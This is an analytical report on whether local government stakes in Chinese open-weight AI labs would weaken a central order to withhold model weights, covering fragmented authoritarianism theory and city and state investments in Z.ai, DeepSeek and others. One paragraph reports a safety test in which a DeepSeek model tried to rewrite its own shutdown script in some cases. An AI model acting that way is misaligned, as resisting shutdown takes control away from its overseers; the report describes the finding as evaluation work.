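# Local government stakes in China's open-weight AI labs and central control over model releases

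## Open weights, the labs and the levels of Chinese government

China's leading artificial intelligence labs release many of their trained models for free, as files that anyone with suitable computers can download, run and alter. Many of these labs are in Hangzhou, Beijing and Shanghai, where local governments help to fund, house and promote the industry. The central leadership sets national AI policy and could at some point tell the labs to stop publishing their models. Cities and provinces with a stake in the labs would then have to help carry out an instruction that hurt their own interests.

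Such an instruction would affect users well outside China. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers of open models accounted for 17.1% of all downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, compared with 15.8% for American developers. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had nearly a billion downloads by August 2026, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

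### What it means to publish weights

A language model is a very large mathematical function that turns input text into output text through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine the output for a given input. During training, the developer runs a great deal of text through the function and adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the output improves. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of the file that stores them has the model.

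The files are large but easy to copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the flagship model of the lab Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Running a model that size is harder and requires many specialised chips. Small models need much less, and Meinhardt and colleagues describe some with around a billion parameters that run on a smartphone.

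An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies and officials usually say "open source", although strictly that term also covers the training data and code, which labs seldom publish in full. A lab can publish some parts of its work and withhold others. On 2 December 2026, the lab DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its models on Huawei's chips but held back several components of its full online service, as Cui (崔) reported in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (2026). An order to withhold weights, in which the central government tells a lab not to publish the parameters of some or all of its models, would still let the lab publish software of this kind.

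Such an order would also leave the lab free to sell access to the model through a website, an app or an API (an application programming interface, which lets other companies' programs send requests to the lab's servers). Users would see only the model's answers, not the weights. The lab could filter requests, close an abusive account, block a country, fix a fault quickly or switch the model off, none of which it can do once someone else runs the weights on their own machines.

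In a recent test, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters. DeepSeek's risk policy, published in December 2026, accounts for this by requiring staff to approve online service and open weights separately, and to test any model intended for download with the service's safeguards off, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

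Publication is also permanent. A lab can delete its own page on Hugging Face, but it cannot delete the copies that others have already made, and it has no list of who holds them. Meinhardt and colleagues note that no central data source fully tracks where open models have spread. Many users also train the models further for a special purpose and publish the results under new names, so the original weights persist in hundreds of other files. Labs have little legal recourse either. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants users an expressly irrevocable right to copy and redistribute them.

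An order to withhold weights therefore works only before they are published, and the time available can be short. Labs often open the online service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, so an official who first heard of the model at its launch would have had less than two weeks to stop their release.

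### The labs and their home governments

The table lists the six labs that matter most here, with where each is based, the province-level government above it, and the status of its main models in early December 2026.

| Lab | City | Province-level government | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Zhejiang | V4.1 Flash open, as were R1 and V3.2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Hangzhou | Zhejiang | Qwen4-Max closed; Qwen4-35B-A3B and the older Qwen3.8-Max open |
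| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Beijing | Beijing | GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash open; GLM-5.4 launched online in November, weights promised |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Beijing | Beijing | K3 and K3.1 Pro open |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | Shanghai | M2 (2025) open; M4, launched in December 2026, too new to classify |
| StepFun | Shanghai | Shanghai | Step-3 (2025) open |

Registry data place DeepSeek in Hangzhou, but press reports disagree about where it is based. ChinaTechNews, for example, calls it a Beijing company. Exovera's *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a profile drawn from Chinese company records, lists a founding date of 17 July 2023, an address in an office tower in Hangzhou's Gongshu District, and that district's market supervision bureau as the registering authority. DeepSeek's terms of use (2026), last updated in March, also name a Hangzhou company as the owner and operator of its products.

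The confusion probably comes from a sister company. Exovera lists a Beijing DeepSeek firm with the same legal representative, and an older DeepSeek user agreement names both the Beijing and Hangzhou companies. So DeepSeek's home governments are those of Gongshu, Hangzhou and Zhejiang, though the Beijing authorities also have a group company in their jurisdiction.

The locations of the other labs' headquarters are less in doubt. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026) lists Beijing Moonshot Technology as the operator, and Alibaba's main campus is in western Hangzhou.

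A closed model in the table does not prove government pressure. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 through its API and apps only, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. This was partly a retreat from openness, but it was also a return to Alibaba's earlier practice of keeping its largest models closed. The previous model, Qwen3.8-Max of August 2026, was the first in the Max line with public weights, according to a post on the Korean forum of the PyTorch software community, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba has continued to open smaller models, and as a company that sells cloud computing, it has commercial reasons for keeping the largest ones closed.

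Z.ai opened GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November. It said that the API would follow once a safety evaluation was complete, and that it planned to release the weights "responsibly", according to Yicai (第一财经) in *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). It gave no date for the weights. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a delay comes from the lab's caution, its business plan or an informal request from an official.

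### Centre, province, city and district

In this report, "the centre" means China's national leadership, which newspapers often call "Beijing". That name would be ambiguous here because the city of Beijing has its own government, with its own interests. The centre consists of the top bodies of the Communist Party, under General Secretary Xi Jinping, and the State Council, China's cabinet, with its ministries and commissions.

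Mainland China has 31 province-level governments below the central government. Most are provinces or autonomous regions, but four are cities: Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing. Ordinary cities come below the provinces, and districts and counties come below the cities. Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, answers to the provincial government, although it ranks slightly above most cities.

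The number of levels between the central government and each lab therefore varies. An instruction that passed through every level to DeepSeek's home district would go from the central government to Zhejiang, then to Hangzhou, then to Gongshu. For Moonshot, it would go to the city of Beijing and then to one of the city's districts. Each extra level adds an office that has to interpret the instruction and find staff to carry it out.

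Every level has a Party committee and a government. The governor or mayor runs the government, but the secretary of the Party committee is the most powerful official.

### Vertical and territorial authority

Most local offices have two superiors. For example, the central Ministry of Commerce writes the trade rules that Zhejiang's Department of Commerce applies and tells it how to apply them. The provincial government provides the department's budget and posts, and the provincial Party leadership chooses its director. Chinese officials call the ministry's vertical authority *tiao* ("strip") and the local government's territorial authority *kuai* ("block").

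The two lines of authority seldom have equal power. For many local offices, the ministry provides what officials call professional guidance, while the territorial government can give orders. The ministry might want a technology export treated strictly while the governor wants a successful local company left alone. The director of the commerce department then has to satisfy both, but officials in Hangzhou decide the department's funding and the director's next job.

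Chinese ministries and provinces have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order. The State Council and the Party leadership can command both. An order to withhold weights would carry much more force if it came from the Party's central leadership than if it came from a single ministry.

The central government has removed some offices from local control entirely. The customs service, for instance, is a single national organisation, so a customs official in Hangzhou does not answer to the mayor. But this does little to help the central government control model weights, which leave the country over the internet without going through customs.

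The appointment system, however, gives local leaders reason to follow the centre, since openly defying it would put their careers at risk. The Party's central leadership selects the Party secretary and governor of every province and can move or remove them at will. Its Organization Department prepares the choice, and provincial people's congresses elect the governors in form only. As a rule, each Party committee picks the leaders one level down, so Hangzhou's committee chooses who runs Gongshu. Because of Hangzhou's special rank, the centre also has the final say over that city's Party secretary and mayor.

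The dependence is partly mutual, however. The Party secretaries of Beijing and Shanghai customarily sit on the Politburo, a body of about two dozen top Party leaders, so they can argue against a policy before it becomes an order. Zhejiang's secretary normally doesn't have a seat.

### The order and the question

No general order to withhold weights had come to light by early December 2026, so much of the argument concerns a hypothetical order. The central government does appear to have considered limits. Government agencies reportedly discussed with Alibaba, Zhipu and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whether foreign users should be able to download their weights, according to Chatham House. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed export rules that cover frontier AI models, though Brand and Lambert (2026) stress in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that this is a draft and that it promises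 automatic approval for open-source technology.

If the central government ordered labs to withhold weights, would local interests make the order weaker, later or narrower? Labs could get around a weaker order because local officials would overlook some releases or grant exceptions freely. A later order would take effect only after labs had published the models it was aimed at, and would be useless for those models. A narrower order would cover fewer labs or models than the central government first intended, because provinces and ministries had bargained over the text. Scholars who consider such bargaining normal in China call the system "fragmented authoritarianism".

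A mild order would not be enough to show local influence, because the centre has its own reasons to like open models. Meinhardt and colleagues trace its support for open-source AI to the 2017 national AI plan, and Xi Jinping promised in July 2026 to help poorer countries gain access to the technology. Meinhardt and colleagues also think that a serious accident or a threat to national security could quickly turn the government against open weights. Even if the centre issued a rule full of exceptions, it might have wanted them itself. Evidence of local influence would have to show that the centre wanted stricter controls than it got, and that a province, city or ministry stood in the way.

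## What the theory of fragmented authoritarianism says

Political scientists have been looking for this kind of obstruction in China for about forty years. Earlier scholars relied mostly on published documents and interviews with refugees, and they tended to describe China in one of two ways. Some described a country that carried out whatever response its top leaders chose to a problem. Others saw a collection of nearly self-contained localities, whose leaders could hide bad news from their superiors and weaken the orders they received. Economic reform from the late 1970s allowed foreign researchers to interview officials and follow individual decisions from office to office. *Policy making in China* (Lieberthal and Oksenberg, 1988) described the bureaucracy between the top leaders and the localities, and this account became the theory of fragmented authoritarianism.

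### How bargaining changes a policy

According to the theory, a large policy usually needs the agreement of several bodies because ministries and provinces have equal rank. A ministry that wants to build a dam, for example, may need a second ministry to approve the investment and a province to resettle the villagers, and either can delay the project. The top leaders cannot settle every dispute, so the ministry often does better to offer the others something in return, such as a share of the electricity or a smaller reservoir.

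Lieberthal and Lampton (1992), in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, define bargaining narrowly as negotiation over resources between units that each have an effective veto. In the introduction, Lieberthal explains why bargaining grew during the reforms. Localities gained money from outside the central budget and could fund their own priorities. Officials who argued for a losing proposal no longer risked a purge, so they argued harder. The leadership asked for serious feasibility studies, and many offices used them to collect evidence for projects they already wanted.

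Bargaining changes the content of a policy. *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (Mertha, 2009) treats as central to the theory the idea that the interests of the bodies that carry out a policy become part of the policy itself. Local interests can therefore weaken a policy without anyone disobeying it. A mayor who ignores an order can lose the job for breaking a rule, but a mayor whose province has negotiated an exemption is complying in full. If local interests weakened an order to withhold model weights in this way, the evidence would be in how the order was drafted, not in violations by labs.

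The word "authoritarianism" also matters, because Lieberthal describes authority as fragmented only below the very top. No law or institution stops the central leaders from redrawing the powers of a ministry or a province, and hardly anyone in the 1980s questioned their right to do so. Even so, central leaders often prefer to win provincial leaders over, because unenthusiastic officials can slow down a big project. Their power also depends on agreement among themselves, because when they are divided or tentative, they issue vague orders that lower officials ignore or find ways around.

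### Ministries and localities

Ministries can weaken a policy without any local government taking part. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng 2020) describes four central bodies that competed to run AI policy: the state planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the cyberspace administration. The 2017 national AI plan placed its implementation office inside the science ministry. That gave the ministry more influence over a research agenda that other ministries and scientists at the national academies had steered.

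A contest between ministries could weaken an order to withhold weights even if the city governments of Hangzhou, Beijing and Shanghai had no stake in the labs. Proof that ministries had weakened a rule would therefore support the theory without showing that local stakes had mattered.

Fragmentation between the centre and the localities works mainly through local offices that have two superiors. Environmental protection is the standard example. *Local Governance in China* describes how prefectures' environmental bureaus tended to side with the prefecture government, which controlled the local distribution of subsidies, rather than with the provincial bureau above them. This lasted well into the 2016–2020 five-year plan, before a reform gave higher-level environmental bureaus more control over lower ones.

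Lieberthal and Lampton find the worst fragmentation between the ministries and the provinces, and highly concentrated power below the provinces. County governments kept firm control of their towns even after market reforms had supposedly freed them. If that still holds, Gongshu District would not be much of an obstacle on its own, since it would follow Hangzhou and Zhejiang. The important leaders would be those of Zhejiang and the cities of Beijing and Shanghai, which deal with the ministries as equals.

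### Where officials bargain less

The evidence for the theory is uneven because foreign researchers in the 1980s had good access to the economic ministries, much less to the personnel and military systems, and almost none to the security services or the Party secretaries who run the provinces. When Lieberthal and Lampton asked specialists to test the theory in other fields, those who covered personnel, education and the military reported far less bargaining. Lieberthal concluded that officials are most likely to bargain where tangible resources are at stake, where both sides need each other and where the rules are not fixed and clear.

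An order to withhold weights would only partly meet these conditions. A city with a successful lab has plenty at stake, but the centre might not need the city's help to enforce the order. Only a few labs release powerful open models, and a ministry can telephone their founders directly, whereas a rule on factory pollution requires inspectors at thousands of sites.

The clarity of a central order would depend on its wording. An order to publish no weights would leave local officials little to interpret, but under an order to publish none that endanger national security, they would have to interpret almost everything. Melanie Manion's chapter in the same volume, on a policy of retiring elderly officials, suggests that this difference would matter. The officials who had to apply that policy treated flexible or ambivalent instructions as no policy at all, and were more likely to act when the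 leadership gave them clear, detailed instructions that reduced their own risk.

The way people describe an issue also affects who gets to bargain over it. Mertha studied three disputes over hydropower and found that journalists, campaign groups and officials from marginal agencies had learned to take part in the bargaining. One dispute concerned a dam near Dujiangyan, an irrigation system more than 2,000 years old. The Cultural Relics Bureau had no standing to object while the project counted as economic development of western China, but it gained standing once opponents recast the issue as the protection of China's heritage. Mertha adds that there is very little deviation from the official line on subjects such as Taiwan and Tibet.

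The same could happen with open weights. If the centre presented its order as a matter of national security, local officials would risk a great deal by arguing. But Xi has also promised poorer countries access to the technology, and a lab or a city could describe open weights as the way to keep that promise. The foreign ministry would then have a reason to take part, and might side with the labs.

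### Selective implementation

A policy can also leave Beijing intact and fail at lower levels of government. In *Selective policy implementation in rural China*, O'Brien and Li (1999) asked how local officials distinguish policies they must carry out from those they can safely ignore. Rural officials pressed villagers to pay their taxes, accept cremation and practise birth control, but neglected the rules against excessive charges and coercion, where compliance was harder to measure. O'Brien and Li trace this selective implementation to the way the Party manages its officials. Each level supervises the one directly below it, officials are held accountable for specific responsibilities, and the mass campaigns of earlier decades have ended.

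Zhou (2010), in *The Institutional Logic of Collusion among Local Governments in China*, found that local governments often form alliances to undermine the original intention of a central policy. An inspector from the next level up may be part of the alliance, so superiors do not always see what is happening.

In a comment on Zhou's article, O'Brien warns against taking the centre's words too literally. The centre announces far more than anyone could carry out, and the system depends on officials ignoring many of its instructions without punishment. A neglected rule may never have been a high priority for the centre, so slack enforcement of a rule on model weights would not by itself show that a city had defied it.

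Publishing weights is unusually visible because the file appears on a public website with a date and the lab's name, so an official in Beijing can check for it without asking officials in Hangzhou. By O'Brien and Li's reasoning, local officials would enforce a plain ban, as they did tax collection and birth control, provided that the centre rewarded compliance and punished failure. They would be more likely to neglect requirements that are hard to measure. For example, an office might approve a model after a superficial safety review, accept a lab's word that a model falls below some threshold, or ignore weights that a lab passes privately to a business partner.

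### Has Xi Jinping ended the pattern?

The theory dates from a time when the centre was handing power to the localities, and Xi has spent more than a decade taking it back. Perry (2024), in *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping*, suggests the name "fused authoritarianism" for Xi's goal of a disciplined Party that is fully loyal to its leader. Xi chairs many of the central commissions that now stand above the ministries and are meant to settle their disputes. An anti-corruption campaign has punished more than four million officials. Ministries and provinces would still have equal rank in such a system, but they would have a superior ready to settle their disputes and good reason to fear prolonging them.

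*The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (Lim 2021) tests this argument on military-civil fusion, Xi's programme to join up civilian and military industry. The test is demanding because few policies have had more of Xi's personal backing. The Party leadership made the programme a national strategy in 2016 and set up a commission under Xi to run it in January 2017. Provinces then created matching bodies.

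Yet about a dozen defence conglomerates still controlled research, production and procurement in their fields, and the planning commission, the military and the agency that oversees state companies seemed to want different things from reform. The centre had also issued no common guideline for the local projects, which were spreading quickly. Lim found too little evidence to conclude that the old pattern had ended, and suggested that the centre might be deliberately leaving localities some freedom to preserve their initiative.

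The early weeks of COVID-19 provide stronger evidence. Perry reviews a study of Wuhan by the political scientist Dali Yang, who blames the delay in responding to the outbreak on fragmented authoritarianism. Twenty years earlier, Yang had set the theory aside because he believed reforms had improved the system. Wuhan's mayor was hoping for promotion and had reason to silence the doctors who tried to raise the alarm. Nobody activated the national reporting system that China had built after the SARS epidemic, and the head of China's disease control centre learned of the outbreak from social media. Once the central government took over, more than ten million people stayed under lockdown for 76 days.

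Other scholars would blame the centre for such a failure. In another book that Perry reviews, Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung describe a system so centralised that officials only make a show of complying and an echo chamber has replaced policy debate. Whichever explanation is right, the centre in Yang's account lost time and information at the start and got obedience once it acted. A few lost weeks, which would hardly matter for many policies, could decide the outcome with open weights, because a lab can publish them within two weeks of launching a model online.

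Several scholars think that strong central power and fragmentation coexist. Brødsgaard, in a chapter of the volume *Chinese Politics as Fragmented Authoritarianism* (2018), prefers the term "integrated fragmentation". He notes that Western scholars broadly agree that a strong Party-state holds the system together while other forces pull it apart. His term shifts the emphasis to what holds the system together, which is probably the Party's control of appointments.

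Defenders of the original theory can reply that it always described the system as authoritarian as well as fragmented. They can also cite Alfred Chan's biography of Xi, another book Perry reviews, which records that Xi has often denounced officials for disobeying orders and defying prohibitions. The Diplomat (2023) adds that Xi has to carry out policy through the bureaucracy and so cannot avoid its divisions.

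Monique Taylor and Jeremy Garlick go further than Brødsgaard and call the system "flexible authoritarianism" in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation*, which summarises their research on foreign policy. The leadership sets broad goals and lets ministries, state companies and even private firms pursue them freely within unwritten but understood limits. It disciplines or replaces those who overstep. Taylor and Garlick cite CEFC, a private company that was supposed to promote Chinese interests in the Czech Republic. A state-owned company replaced it after its senior figures were accused of corruption and it failed to pay for agreed investments.

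This account fits the labs quite well. It would mean that the centre allows their releases because it finds them useful, and could quickly stop them. But Taylor and Garlick's cases all come from foreign policy, and an order on weights would also be industrial policy, where local governments have more at stake. Taylor and Garlick also treat many apparent inconsistencies in Chinese policy as deliberate attempts to confuse rivals, which makes it hard to say what evidence would prove them wrong.

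While the central government is content with labs releasing models, continued releases cannot show which theory is right, because both predict them. The theories make different predictions only when the central government wants the releases to stop.

### Local interests in AI policy

Three studies apply these ideas to AI. In one, Zeng disputes the common foreign view that China's AI plans were a single national effort directed from the top. Fourteen provinces published 20 AI plans between them in 2015 and 2016, before the national plan came out. Many later plans continued or modified these, and Zeng argues that some provinces relabelled old plans as responses to the central government to win its support. Provinces competed for the same companies and engineers with tax breaks, cheap rent and subsidies.

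Local targets also exceeded the national one. The State Council wanted a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, while the targets of just 11 provinces added up to 344 billion. One estimate put the industry's actual size in 2019 at 57 billion. Zeng concludes that local governments wanted economic growth and paid little attention to China's competition with the United States.

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, checked this more systematically. They searched two databases and provincial governments' websites, and gathered 580 documents that those governments had issued between 2017 and 2022 with "artificial intelligence" in the title. They then compared the 2017 national plan with the provinces' AI plans, counting references to subjects such as national security, defence and international competition, and adding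 up the output targets.

| | National plan | Provincial plans combined |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of international competition or competitiveness | 14 | 11 |
| Mentions of national security | 8 | 4 |
| Mentions of defence | 11 | 14 |
| Target for core AI industry, 2020 | 150 billion yuan | 432 billion yuan |
| Target for core AI industry, 2025 | 400 billion yuan | 704 billion yuan |

The provincial mention counts are totals across some two dozen governments, so the average plan barely mentions these subjects. Beijing's and Shanghai's plans do not mention them at all. The references to defence come mostly from provinces with large military industries, such as Shaanxi and Sichuan, which saw those industries as a market for AI. Anhui's plan mentions competition, but with other Chinese provinces. The combined output targets are higher than Zeng's because Khanal and colleagues covered more provinces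 and estimated figures for some of the missing years.

These counts are good evidence of what provinces hope to gain from AI, but weaker evidence of how they would react to a security order. A province has no army or foreign policy, so one would expect its development plan to be about companies and jobs. If the plan does not mention national security, the province's leaders would not necessarily resist the centre when it invoked national security.

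Khanal and colleagues also asked why some provinces responded to the national plan faster than others. They ranked 30 provinces by the strength of their AI companies and universities, by income per head, and by political weight, measured by each province's ties to members of the Party's Central Committee. They then used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome.

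Provinces with strong companies, political weight and weaker universities appeared to move faster. But Anhui, one of the four provinces that fit this description, took 623 days, longer than most, so this result is weak evidence. It is more useful to note that stronger provinces generally took longer. The authors suggest that weaker provinces copied the central text while richer ones rewrote it to suit themselves. Zhejiang took 136 days and Shanghai 412. Beijing took almost six years, perhaps because its lead in AI gave it little need for a plan.

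Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that this local freedom has since shrunk. Bartley describes a hybrid system in which local governments still compete where growth and markets matter most, but the centre takes direct control of technologies it considers strategically vital. The main example is computer chips, where China aimed to make 70% of its own by 2025 and had reached an estimated 30% by 2024, while American export bans cut off foreign supplies. Bartley dates the turn towards central coordination to 2022, and notes that Xi publicly criticised reckless local investment in strategic industries in July 2025.

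Bartley seems right about the direction of change, but the evidence is thin for AI models. It concerns chips, data centres and wasteful spending, and one of the two policy documents cited for the 2022 shift dates from 2021. The central government could want fewer duplicate data centres without wanting to control what a lab in Hangzhou releases. But if it came to see the weights of the best models as it sees advanced chips, Bartley's argument implies that local governments would have little say.

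All three studies are about promoting AI. When the centre asks provinces to build an AI industry, they can obey while enriching themselves, and the dispute is over who gets the money. An order to withhold model weights would require them to accept a loss. Local leaders who compete for higher office through growth figures would have a motive to resist that they did not have in 2017. They would also have more to fear, because they could no longer present their own interests as enthusiasm for the national plan. The studies show that local and central priorities differ, but not which would prevail if the centre issued such an order.

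### Predictions for an order to withhold weights

If the theory holds for open weights, officials should soften an order to withhold them as they draft it. They would add exemptions to a strict early version that matched the requests of a particular ministry or province, such as extra time for releases a lab had already announced. A strict order issued without consultation that stayed strict would count against this prediction.

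If the theory is right, labs and cities should also take longer to comply with a notice from a single ministry than with a decision of the Party leadership, especially one on national security. If every lab stopped publishing at once because one ministry told them to, equal rank between ministries and provinces would be a much smaller obstacle than the theory implies.

If local officials implement policy selectively, compliance should be best where the centre can see it. The largest models would disappear from public libraries, while local offices would pay less attention to smaller models, private sharing and the quality of safety reviews. It would be evidence against this prediction if local offices were equally strict in these less visible areas, or if labs kept openly publishing their largest models for months after a clear ban that the centre treated as a priority, and nobody was punished.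 In that second case, local governments would have more power than O'Brien and Li's account allows.

The most direct way to test whether local stakes matter is to compare cities. A city with a large investment in a lab should grant exceptions more readily, or report a planned release later, than a city with little at stake. If both enforced the order on the same day and in the same way, the investment would have made no difference. A rush of releases just before the deadline would count as local obstruction only if a local office had known of the plans and kept them from the central government, since labs could hurry without officials' help.

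## What provinces and cities have invested in the labs

A lab's local government investors do not always come from its home city. State investors from Hangzhou joined a funding round of more than a billion yuan for Z.ai, a Beijing lab. DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, raised about 156 billion yuan in 2026, but no fund belonging to the city appears among its direct investors. Local governments also help labs without taking shares, such as by providing cheap computing time and office space.

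### How a guidance fund works

Much of the local money moves through government guidance funds, state-backed funds that buy stakes in firms to steer or attract industry. A city's finance bureau or a city-owned company provides the first money, often through a fund of funds, which invests in smaller funds rather than in companies. Professional managers, many of them private, run these smaller funds and raise the rest of the capital from insurers, companies and wealthy families. They buy shares in young firms and sell them some years later, ideally after the firms have listed on a stock exchange. The city can then reinvest its share of the proceeds.

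In January 2026 Shanghai's three leading industry funds of funds chose 17 sub-funds, six of them for AI, after 53 organisations had applied. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026), the city's funds of funds planned to contribute 4.71 billion yuan, about a fifth of the sub-funds' combined size of 22.89 billion. If one of these sub-funds bought 1% of a lab, the city would in effect own about 0.2% of it, and the sub-fund's manager would cast the votes.

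Besides seeking a financial return, city funds have traditionally required the firms they invest in to open an office, factory or research centre in the city. These conditions, which the central government has since tried to limit, help to explain why a city buys shares in a lab based elsewhere.

A city's interest in a lab's share price is also temporary because of how the funds are designed. Once a fund manager has sold the shares, the manager loses nothing if a new rule lowers their price.

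### Z.ai's government shareholders

Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, has the longest list of local state investors. The Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the city controls, first invested an undisclosed sum in March 2024. According to Shen in the South China Morning Post, it acquired a 1.49% stake on 1 November, and funds controlled by Shenzhen and by Hubei province invested the same day. *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO* (Chang and Li, 2025) names another Beijing state investor, Zhongguancun Science City.

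Shen's report, which relies on a company database, gives the price of the 1.49% stake as 465,090 yuan. That is almost certainly the amount added to Z.ai's registered capital, a nominal figure far below what investors pay. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures Over US$ 138 Million in Strategic Funding* values the company at 20 billion yuan a few months later. At that valuation, the stake would have been worth about 300 million yuan.

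More cities invested in Z.ai in 2025, as it prepared to list. In March, a Hangzhou city investment fund and the state capital company of the city's Shangcheng District contributed to a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan. According to TMTPost, this was the first time Hangzhou's state capital had invested in a large-model company. Zhuhai Huafa Group, a state-owned company in the southern city of Zhuhai, added 500 million yuan, according to Caixin Global (2025), and state investors in Chengdu followed.

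On 2 July 2025, two Shanghai state investors, Pudong Venture Capital Group and Zhangjiang Group, announced a 1 billion yuan investment in Z.ai (Zhipu AI), according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025). The deal came with a plan to build AI infrastructure in Shanghai. By then Z.ai had raised more than 3 billion yuan of state capital since March, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms*.

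Half a dozen local governments from different parts of China would lose money if a central order damaged Z.ai, and several of them could complain to the ministries. But most of them have no authority over the company. Hangzhou, for example, cannot grant a Beijing lab an exception or choose not to report its next release. Beijing's city government and its districts have the local offices that would deal with Z.ai, so only their stake gives an enforcer a financial reason to be lenient. The other governments also hold small stakes, and each might prefer to leave the lobbying to someone else.

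### MiniMax, StepFun and Moonshot

The Shanghai lab MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, around the same time as three of the city's chip companies. Wallstreetcn's *Behind this wave of AI companies going public* (2026) reports that Shanghai state capital backed all four and kept investing in the industry during a two-year slump. The article presents the city as building an AI industry for the long term and helping firms after investing in them. It is unclear how much of MiniMax the city owned at the listing, and therefore how much it could lose.

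StepFun announced in December 2024 that Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, a city-owned company, had joined its latest funding round. StepFun raised a reported $717 million more in early 2026. Moonshot, in Beijing, raised $700 million at a $10 billion valuation in January. Fortune (2026) lists the $717 million and $700 million rounds among those funded by government entities and state-backed corporations, but does not name a city or provincial fund in either. The term "state-backed" is weak evidence that the city of Beijing has invested in Moonshot, because it also covers national state companies and central ministries' funds.

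| Lab | Home | Known local state investors | Known amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Beijing | Beijing, Shenzhen, Hubei, Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu, Shanghai | 1.49% stake for Beijing's AI fund in 2024; over 3 billion yuan of state capital from March to July 2025 |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | Shanghai | Unclear |
| StepFun | Shanghai | Shanghai | Unclear |
| Moonshot | Beijing | None clearly identified | – |
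| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Zhejiang province, through a private manager's funds | Up to about 1.7 billion yuan |

### Who owns DeepSeek?

DeepSeek is "now partially state-owned", according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an August report by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) on the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. A stake held by Hangzhou or Zhejiang would support the idea that local stakes might weaken an order to withhold weights, while a stake held by the central government would give it another way to influence the lab.

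DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, when it raised about 51 billion yuan, including some 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Other investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. They received no votes and agreed not to sell for five years, The Decoder (2026) reported. The one exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly and kept its votes.

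The exception was a small stake held by the national fund, which invested about 980 million yuan for about 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to share registration data in a July report by 科创板日报 (the STAR Market Daily). The fund was the only state shareholder on the register when Graylin and colleagues published their description. In May, The Next Web's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*, referring to China's national fund for the chip industry, had suggested a far larger role for the state.

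The national AI fund is mainly a central body, though Shanghai has a part in it. Its 60.06 billion yuan of capital comes from the third phase of the Big Fund and from a fund manager under a Shanghai state-asset company, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. The third phase has 19 shareholders. TrendForce lists among them the finance ministry, an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank, several large state banks and Shanghai Guosheng Group, which belongs to the city of Shanghai. Neither source names a shareholder from Zhejiang.

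DeepSeek completed its second round in the autumn, raising about 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion. State investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. They therefore invested about 28 billion yuan for 4.6% of the company. Including what remains of the national fund's first purchase, the state's share is a little under 5%.

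Nearly all of this is central money. The second round's investors hold their shares through a partnership whose owners appear in the company register, and 科创板日报's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) printed the full list of 31 new partners. The largest state partners are China Mobile and the broker Citic Securities, with 7.65% of the partnership each. A fund linked to China Life, the state insurer, has 4.78%, China Telecom has 2.87%, and two vehicles of the investment bank CICC have 1.91% between them. Together these hold almost 25%. The national AI fund's second investment of about 1 billion yuan brings the total to nearly 26% of the round, and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC may account for the rest of the 27%.

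Central state bodies are the leading shareholders of the telecoms companies, the insurer, the broker and the investment bank. One of the CICC vehicles involves a steel group owned by Hebei province, so a little of this money may be local, but Hebei has no authority over DeepSeek. The list includes no funds belonging to Hangzhou or Gongshu District.

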